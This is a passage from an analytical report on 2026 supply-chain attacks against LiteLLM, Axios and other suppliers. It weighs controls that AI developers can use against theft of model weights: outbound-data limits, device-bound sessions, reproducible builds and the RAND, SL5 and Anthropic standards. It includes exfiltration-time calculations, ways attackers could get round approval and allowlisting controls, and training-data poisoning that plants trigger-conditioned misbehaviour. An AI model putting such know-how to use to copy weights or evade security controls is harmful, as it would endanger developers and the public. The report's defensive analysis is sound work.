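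The number of files is a poor guide to the number of victims. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* reports that 434,000 automated build pipelines may have been exposed, a figure that seems to count each file as a separate pipeline. The malware in one of the two versions ran every time Python started, so a single pipeline could have produced many files.

The archive also probably didn't come entirely from 40 minutes of LiteLLM downloads. Socket put LiteLLM's downloads in October at about 23 million a week, or roughly 91,000 in an average 40 minutes. If the March rate was similar, each download would have had to produce nearly five files, even if every user had received a malicious version. SOCRadar reports that, according to newer analysis, the exposure began before the malicious versions appeared. The tampered copy of Trivy had been available since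 19 March, so some of the secrets may have come from companies that ran Trivy and never installed LiteLLM.

Linking a file to a company can be difficult too. Hudson Rock found one set of stolen data with an email address from the broadcaster SiriusXM, but server names in it pointed to AdsWizz, a SiriusXM subsidiary. Many other files contained passwords and keys but nothing to identify their owner, so some organisations may not know they need to replace them.

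Even a correct link does not show that attackers broke into the company. CloudSEK stressed that it had measured exposure and had not confirmed any breaches. If a build machine at NVIDIA, for example, had sent its secrets to TeamPCP, the consequences would depend on what those secrets gave access to and whether NVIDIA replaced them before anyone tried to use them. CloudSEK noted that removing LiteLLM does not revoke credentials that have already been copied.

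### The key LiteLLM forgot to revoke

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March. It began publishing from a private repository, signed its Docker images and allowed releases only from an account tied to a particular laptop in its office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. But on 21 October, attackers got LiteLLM's own release system to build, sign and publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

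The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, which draws on LiteLLM's own investigation, traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. LiteLLM soon removed the file but never revoked the key.

On 10 October, more than four months later, an attacker used the key to get into the agent system. LiteLLM had given that system a GitHub token belonging to one of the organisation's owners so that agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The token allowed much more than this task required, and it gave the attacker full control of every LiteLLM repository. The attacker then used automated jobs to extract similar tokens belonging to two engineers.

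Earlier in the week of the malicious release, LiteLLM had also relaxed its main safeguard so that engineers could send out fixes more often. It temporarily allowed any two of them to start and approve a release without the office laptop. The attacker met the two-person requirement alone by using one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

The attacker got the malware into the signed release by redirecting the release system from the real repository, BerriAI/litellm, to one with an added hyphen, Berri-AI/litellm. As at Safe, the genuine source code stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the malware.

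On 23 October, LiteLLM traced the attack to the leaked key and said some of its early statements had been wrong. News reports from the first days, such as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), give the company's initial explanation of how the attacker got the tokens. LiteLLM had suspected a recently patched software flaw. It also thought the attacker had found the tokens in its logs, where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes caused them to appear.

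### What the October attackers did with the credentials

The malicious package was on PyPI for about an hour and three-quarters, and the Docker images stayed available for almost an hour longer. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. LiteLLM is normally downloaded 23 million times a week, or around 237,000 times in an hour and three-quarters, so perhaps one download in five was of the malicious version. Most of the others were presumably of an older version. The number of infected organisations must be well below 49,000, because a company's automated builds can download the same package many times.

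The malware collected cloud logins, browser passwords and SSH keys, which partly overlapped with what the March malware had collected. It also looked for the login files of AI programming assistants, including Codex and Claude, and for the credentials LiteLLM stores to access AI companies' models. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the malware also installed a backdoor. Companies that used LiteLLM's private registry for business customers did not receive the malicious version.

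About four and a half hours after the malicious package appeared, the attacker was testing which AI models could be used with stolen AWS logins. Wiz said this matched "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services through someone else's cloud account and leave the owner to pay. This is outside evidence that the attacker stole working credentials and tried to use them, but as of 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, according to Martin.

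Nobody had identified the attacker by then either. The second attack resembled TeamPCP's in March, but credential-stealing malware is so common that the resemblance does not show the same group carried out both. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP. Martin reports no link between the men and the October release.

### Whether attackers reached model weights

None of these intrusions is known to have given attackers access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Outsiders could examine the malicious packages and some of the stolen data but not the AI developers' systems, so they could have missed such access.

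| Intrusion in 2026 | Attributed to | What the affected organisation found | What outsiders established |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI through Axios, March | CryptoCore, a North Korean group | Malware ran in the signing job but probably did not copy the certificate | The Axios releases were malicious |
| OpenAI through TanStack, May | TeamPCP | Malware copied credentials from internal repositories | The TanStack packages were malicious |
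| LiteLLM through Trivy, March | TeamPCP | An attacker published two malicious versions | The archive contains genuine data from several victims |
| LiteLLM through a leaked key, October | Nobody yet | An attacker controlled its repositories and release system | Someone tested credentials stolen from users |

OpenAI said after both incidents that it had found no evidence that its intellectual property was compromised. Its intellectual property presumably includes its model weights, although neither statement mentions them. The finding depends on OpenAI's logs and how thoroughly it searched them. In the TanStack case, the malware acted with two employees' access, and OpenAI has not described how far that access extended beyond the affected repositories.

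The October attacker was interested in using AI models rather than stealing them. Someone with a stolen AWS account can send a model questions and receive answers, but the weights stay on the provider's servers. The account's owner pays for the use, and the developer keeps control of the model.

Stolen credentials could still help attackers reach the model weights. A cloud login copied from a build machine might open the storage where a company keeps its models, or lead to another login that does. The copied login could also stay useful for months, so the lack of any known theft of weights so far is only modest evidence that the stolen credentials could not lead to one.

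Copying the weights of a large model would take much longer than copying a password. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would fill a terabyte, more than six times the size of the archive that Hudson Rock examined. An attacker could copy a cryptocurrency key, which fits in 32 bytes, almost instantly, but would have to move the terabyte out of the company without anyone stopping the transfer.

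## Which supplier controls would protect AI developers

Attackers who break into one of an AI developer's suppliers must still reach the computers that hold the model's weights and copy a very large file out of the company. The North Korean intrusions are a good test of which controls would block the way in, because investigators have traced many of the steps. The intrusions are a poorer guide to how long an AI developer would have to react, because stealing a model takes longer than getting a payment approved.

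### From a supplier to the weights

| Supplier's position | Closest North Korean case | What attackers would get | What they would still need to steal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package in a build job | Axios | The job's passwords and tokens | One that opens the model storage |
| Package in training code | None known | Code running beside the weights | A way to send them out |
| Device management | JumpCloud | Staff laptops | A login with access to weights, and perhaps a colleague's approval |
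| Page for approving access | Safe | A false approval | Time to copy before the permission expires |
| Outside evaluator | None known | The evaluator's access to the model | Usually a separate break-in at the developer |
| Data supplier | None known | Influence over what the model learns | A separate break-in, unless tampering is the aim |

Where a malicious package runs determines how close it brings attackers to a model's weights. OpenAI's signing job held a certificate, but OpenAI did not mention any access to its models. A malicious package in training code is more dangerous because that code has to read and write the weights. Anthropic (2026) lists plans from October 2024 that include giving researchers tools without direct access to weights, which would reduce the number of programs that have such access.

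*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own laptops, though this would probably become less common. Attackers who controlled such a laptop would only have to copy the file. On other laptops, they would have to wait for an employee to log in to a system that holds weights.

North Korean attackers might then need a second employee's help. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which anyone who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, which expires automatically. If attackers controlled the page that displays these requests, they could show the colleague a harmless request and submit a different one, as they did at Bybit. The false approval would give them temporary access rather than the model itself.

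Outside evaluators test a model's abilities, safety or security for its developer. Many need only an interface that accepts questions and returns answers, so an evaluator's stolen account would not give an attacker direct access to the weights. The account could still help the attacker misuse the model, because Anthropic exempts some vetted users from certain safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites research in which attackers recovered approximate weights or details of a model's design through such an interface. An attacker might instead train an imitation on the model's answers.

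Data suppliers matter more for tampering than for theft. CoSAI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that attackers can plant material on web pages that developers later collect for training. A few carefully made examples could teach a model to misbehave only under particular conditions. The attackers would not need to copy anything out, so the model's size would not hinder them.

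Cloud companies that host a developer's models may already have the weights on their machines, so someone who broke into one could skip most of the steps in the table. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people and approval for access.

### How long copying takes

A signature can move any amount of cryptocurrency at once. Copying a model takes

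*t* = *Nb* / 8*R*

seconds, where *N* is the number of weights, *b* the number of bits used for each one and *R* the outbound rate in bytes per second. For the one-terabyte model described earlier, *N* is a trillion and *b* is eight.

Attackers may not need to steal the whole terabyte. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who found that attackers could probably compress a model to about one bit per weight if they retrained it after the theft. That would shrink the terabyte to 125 gigabytes.

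| Outbound rate | 1 terabyte | 125 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MB/s | 2.8 hours | 21 minutes |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 35 hours |
| 0.1 MB/s | 116 days | 14 days |

The Bybit theft came 17 days after the attackers infected the laptop at Safe. At 1 MB/s, they could have copied a terabyte in about 12 days. Even at 0.1 MB/s, they could have taken a compressed copy of it before the theft. A limit on outbound data would therefore have done little to protect a company that took as long as Safe to notice an intruder, unless the limit was very low or the copying itself raised an alarm.

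Companies could download the malicious Axios releases for about three hours, but a backdoor on a laptop could have kept working for weeks afterwards. At 10 MB/s, attackers could have copied roughly 100 gigabytes every three hours. They could have taken only 6 gigabytes from a build machine that shut down after ten minutes.

Safe's attackers spent two weeks in its cloud account before changing the website, but other attackers have moved much faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud account in about three hours. If the account had held a one-terabyte model and allowed outbound transfers at 10 MB/s, they could have copied the model within a day and a half of stealing the token.

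Stealing a model is also harder to detect than stealing cryptocurrency. Bybit learned of its loss within half an hour because the money was gone. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the developer can detect the theft only from traffic and access records. The extra time needed to copy a model therefore helps the developer only if someone is monitoring that traffic and those records.

Other secrets are much smaller than weights. According to a RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights (the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress), companies spread these insights across code, documents, messages and people's expertise. At 10 MB/s, attackers could copy 100 megabytes of research code in ten seconds, which makes an AI developer nearly as exposed to this kind of theft as someone who holds a cryptocurrency key.

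### Controls on laptops and logins

A company that allows only managed devices refuses logins from computers it doesn't control. At 3CX, this could have stopped the attackers from using the employee's stolen login over the VPN, provided they had not also infected a company laptop. It would not have helped at JumpCloud, where the engineer was using a company computer. The policy requires buying laptops for everyone who needs access, including contractors.

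Anthropic goes further by letting only approved programs run on its devices, a practice called allowlisting. It claims only that this and its monitoring software block "less sophisticated malware". A strict list would probably have kept X_TRADER off a 3CX laptop, because nobody at 3CX knew of a reason to want the program. Allowlisting would be less effective against a malicious package, because the package's code runs inside a programming tool the company has already approved. A list that approves publishers rather than exact files would also have accepted the tampered 3CX app.

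Device-bound sessions address the token theft in the Safe and LayerZero intrusions. The service ties each session to a secret key that never leaves the laptop's hardware, so a copied token does not work on another computer. This would have stopped Safe's attackers from using the developer's tokens on their own machines, as they did. They could still have sent their requests through the infected laptop, but only while it was switched on and connected, and any monitoring software there would have had another chance to detect them.

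The main difficulty with tying sessions to devices is that every service has to support it. Where a service does not, a company can restrict access to requests from its own network addresses, which would have blocked the ExpressVPN connections at Safe. Anthropic's list of controls includes session timeouts and rules that depend on the circumstances of a login, but not tying sessions to devices. Timeouts alone did little at Safe. Neither device-tied sessions nor address restrictions protect a long-lived token that a service accepts from anywhere, such as the one the attackers used to publish Axios.

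JumpCloud's management agent could have been built to run only scripts that the customer had signed with a key held outside JumpCloud. It would then have rejected the instructions that the attackers wrote into JumpCloud's database. The agent's maker would have to build this check, which would slow urgent fixes and would fail if the attackers could send out a new version of the agent without it. For the few machines that can reach model weights, not installing the agent is safer, as it is for computers that approve cryptocurrency transfers.

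Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests that developers guard against opportunistic theft of weights with a popular control, central management of outside applications and software updates. This would help keep programs like X_TRADER off staff computers and ensure that every laptop has the right settings. But whoever runs the central system can install software on all those laptops, and attackers gained this kind of power by compromising JumpCloud. The control is much safer if changes need two people's approval and the system cannot reach the machines that hold weights.

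### Controls on packages and builds

Pinning a package to an exact version and waiting before accepting new ones both keep a company's computers from installing a malicious release as soon as it is published. A one-day wait would have excluded the malicious versions of Axios and LiteLLM, which were removed within hours. It would not have stopped the tampered 3CX app, which Mac users could get for about six weeks, or typo-crypto, whose malicious file seems to have gone unreported for about a year.

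Waiting to install updates also delays security fixes. Anthropic found criminals racing to exploit flaws that software makers had just patched, so a company that waits a week for every update would be exposed to those attacks for longer. It could install urgent fixes immediately, but attackers who control a maintainer's account can label their own release an urgent fix, so someone would have to check each exception.

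Waiting to install new releases works partly because other people install the malware first and report it, but scanners can also flag it before anyone has installed it. Users were among the first to report the Axios compromise, though Socket's scanner had flagged the added package before the first malicious Axios release.

In the second incident at OpenAI, the two infected computers did not yet have the company's release delay, which shows how important it is to cover every computer. If a company applies the delay to 99% of its 3,000 laptops, the other 30 can still download a malicious package on the day it is released. Making all the laptops download packages through one internal store that applies the delay would remove most of that risk.

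With isolated builds, a supplier builds its software on machines that ordinary staff logins cannot reach, and starts each build on a clean machine with only the secrets it needs. At 3CX, this would have made it much harder for the attackers to get from one employee's VPN login to the build servers. At LiteLLM, it would have kept the tampered security scanner away from the publishing tokens. Isolation slows engineers down, because they can no longer log in to a build machine to fix a problem.

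With reproducible builds, two separate systems turn the same source code into identical files, so any difference between the files is a warning. At 3CX, a second system that the attackers had not reached would have produced an app without their code. Comparing the live file on Safe's website with a fresh build would have shown that the file had been changed. The same check would have caught LiteLLM's October release, which came from a lookalike repository. But if both systems download the same malicious version of Axios, their output will match, and the malicious installation script will already have run on both.

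AI developers can apply this check to their software but not easily to a model. Repeating a large training run could cost many millions of dollars, and small differences in the order of calculations can change the result. A developer that suspects tampering has to examine the data, the training records and the model's behaviour instead.

Several developers and standards bodies recommend SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for recording how software was made. At its lowest build level, the publisher provides a provenance record, which shows where a file came from. The next level requires a hosted build service that signs the record, and the level above that requires stronger separation between builds. Customers can then reject a package whose record is missing or names the wrong source.

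A customer who required provenance, a signed record from Axios's build system, would have rejected both compromised versions, because the attackers published them from the command line. Adventures in Nodeland, a programming newsletter, argues that provenance would not have saved Axios, because the attackers were acting as the real maintainer and the build system would have signed their release. This is right about what provenance proves, but to get that signature, the attackers would have had to put their change through the project on GitHub, where other people could have seen it.

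### Controls on approvals and outbound data

An independent display would block the step that mattered most in the Bybit attack. At an AI developer, it would show the colleague who approves access which files the request covers, which computer will receive them and how long access will last. The display should not depend on the page that created the request, and the approval should be valid only for those exact details. A physical security key alone would repeat the problem of blind signing, because it verifies who approved a request but not what the request was.

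A second display takes time and money to run, and people who approve dozens of requests a week will stop reading them carefully. It also protects only the access that people approve. The servers that answer customers' questions read the weights continuously, so nobody can approve each read. Attackers who took over one of those servers would not need to get a false request approved.

Limits on outbound data work however the attackers got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that attackers cannot steal more than 10 gigabytes from a data centre that lets only 10 gigabytes out. The limit has to cover all traffic from every machine that holds the model weights, or attackers could split the file and send the pieces by separate routes.

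Limiting outgoing data is difficult because customers need data from the same machines. At 1 MB/s, a data centre could send plain text to 10,000 people at 100 characters a second each. A popular service would need far more, and images and video would use up the allowance quickly. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the text, which shrinks much more than weights do, and having the most capable model send only short answers to a weaker model that writes the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes allowing each outgoing message only in reply to an incoming request. Malware could then not send data unprompted, but attackers with a customer account could supply the requests.

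Anthropic has adopted limits on outbound data, which it called preliminary in May 2025. It expected to lower them until stealing model weights unnoticed became very difficult. It also found that setting the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect intruders.

These limits do not protect small secrets, prevent tampering, or cover copies of the weights stored elsewhere. They are still the best protection for the weights, because a developer cannot foresee every supplier that attackers might use. For code-signing certificates, cloud logins and research code, release delays and isolated builds matter more.

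### What developers and standards bodies require

Most plans for protecting weights draw on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It defines five security levels, from SL1, which protects against amateurs, to SL5, for a developer that a leading state has made a priority target. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo lists the report's three kinds of supply-chain attack: through services and equipment a company uses, through code it builds into its own, and through vendors with access to its information. The JumpCloud compromise fits the first kind and the Axios compromise fits the second.

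| Standard or plan | What it asks about suppliers | Which attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, May 2025 | Package checks, SLSA builds, vetted hardware vendors, equivalent controls at hosting partners | States that target Anthropic specifically, about ten groups with state-level resources, and insiders with access to weights |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, July 2026 | At least the ASL-3 protections, with SL4 as a recommendation for the industry | Its recommendations leave out states bound by a credible safety regime |
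| SL5 draft standard, March 2026 | Supplier inventory, continuous assessment, contract terms that extend to subcontractors | No human attackers, but it postpones measures specific to misaligned AI |
| NIST's control catalogue | Baselines of controls that organisations adapt | None by name, since the baselines follow the harm a failure would cause |

The exclusions in the ASL-3 standard are hard to apply to North Korean groups. The standard covers state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques but not those that single out Anthropic, for example with a new method of attack. The malicious Axios release would seem to be covered because it went to everyone, while an intrusion planned around one valuable target, like the one at Safe, would not. The Mastra attack began with an untargeted package, and operators then took over selected computers by hand, so a developer's standard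 could cover a group at the start of an attack and exclude it later in the same attack.

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its safeguards were meant to stop. This group includes anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process model weights. Attackers who controlled such a person's laptop would look like that person in the records. The safeguards would still have to stop criminals who did this, even though their activity would look much like an excluded threat.

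The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* also argues that the standard covers corporate espionage teams, including any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which supply cloud services as well as developing AI. If so, Anthropic has to protect its weights from some of the companies it depends on, which is much harder than protecting them from unrelated attackers.

Anthropic does list supply-chain attacks among the six routes it considered, and it reported adding more than 100 controls and having 5.2% of its staff in security work. Its October 2024 plans were in some ways more specific than its May 2025 report. The plans included scanning every incoming package and requiring provenance for packages, while the report mentions only "dependency scanning" and "package verification". Outsiders cannot tell from those terms whether the controls would stop a package like the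 malicious version of Axios.

Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the more dangerous models, it lists security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL4 as an industry recommendation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own requirements, but did not lower any existing protection. Under the industry recommendations, developers would defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, presumably including North Korea, but the recommendations are not binding.

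*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most demanding plan. It assumes an attack operation comparable to 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion and several years. Model weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only tested and signed code. Hardware would limit how much data could leave, and staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted disks. The draft acknowledges that these restrictions could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

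These measures would have stopped most of the North Korean attacks, but testing and signing would not always have been enough. 3CX's tampered app was signed, and its malicious code stayed inactive for at least a week, so a short test could have missed it. However, the code could not have fetched its instructions from GitHub inside an enclave with no outside connection.

A more basic gap in the draft's contract terms is that they reach only companies linked by contracts. Under the draft, developers would have each supplier pass security requirements on to its own contractors. But Axios's maintainer had no contract with most of the companies that used his package, and Trading Technologies had none with 3CX. A software inventory would include Axios even if a supplier inventory did not. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed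 to the draft, though it says contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

NIST, the American standards agency, publishes general controls that many of these plans reuse. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) adds controls for companies that use predictive AI and assumes they already meet its "Moderate" baseline. RAND asks for more at its upper security levels, and *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that RAND mentions NIST's standards for high-impact systems at SL4. A developer that followed only NIST's outline would therefore fall short of the level Anthropic recommends for the industry.

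Other guidance focuses on checking what arrives. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the US National Security Agency and its allies recommend malware scans, hashes, digital signatures and a register of verified model versions. Hashes and signatures reveal changes made to a file after its release, but the 3CX attackers changed the software before its release. For data, Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) recommends "know your supplier" checks on the other organisations involved. These checks are harder to do when the data comes from millions of web pages.

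### Whether to use fewer suppliers

A company with fewer suppliers gives attackers fewer ways in and shares its secrets with fewer outsiders. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes one ShinyHunters affiliate who broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In several other intrusions, the criminals stole a target's AI keys from its software suppliers, and they used one of those keys for about three weeks. A developer that had given its keys to fewer suppliers would have had fewer places to check.

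Replacing a supplier with something built in-house can make matters worse. The company's own engineers become the people attackers need to deceive, as they were at JumpCloud and Safe. In-house systems can also let attackers in. LiteLLM's October compromise came through its own experimental agent system and release process, despite the improvements it had made since March. Outsiders found the Axios malware quickly because thousands of people use the package and several companies scan it, but no outsiders would be checking a private replacement. The new program would probably still use open-source packages.

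Thiergart and colleagues take a middle position in their draft. They reserve custom development for critical components whose supply-chain risk is unacceptable, and expect the developer to keep the source code, build scripts and tests needed to maintain them. Custom development is realistic for a small, single-purpose program inside a weight enclave. It makes much less sense for encryption or an operating system, where a small team is likely to introduce mistakes that a widely used product has already fixed.

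The same draft recommends a diverse set of suppliers, which seems to contradict the case for having fewer. Whether a second supplier helps depends on how the company connects it. Suppose two suppliers each have a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, independently. If attackers can get in through either one, the risk is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. If they have to compromise both, it is 0.02², or 0.04%. The draft applies the safer arrangement to links between sites, where data must pass through two encryption devices from different makers. KelpDAO relied on a single verifier, so attackers had to deceive only one company's systems.

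Suppliers can remove some access without building a replacement. Removing Trading Technologies' retired installer, Axios's old publishing token or LiteLLM's leaked key would have taken little effort.
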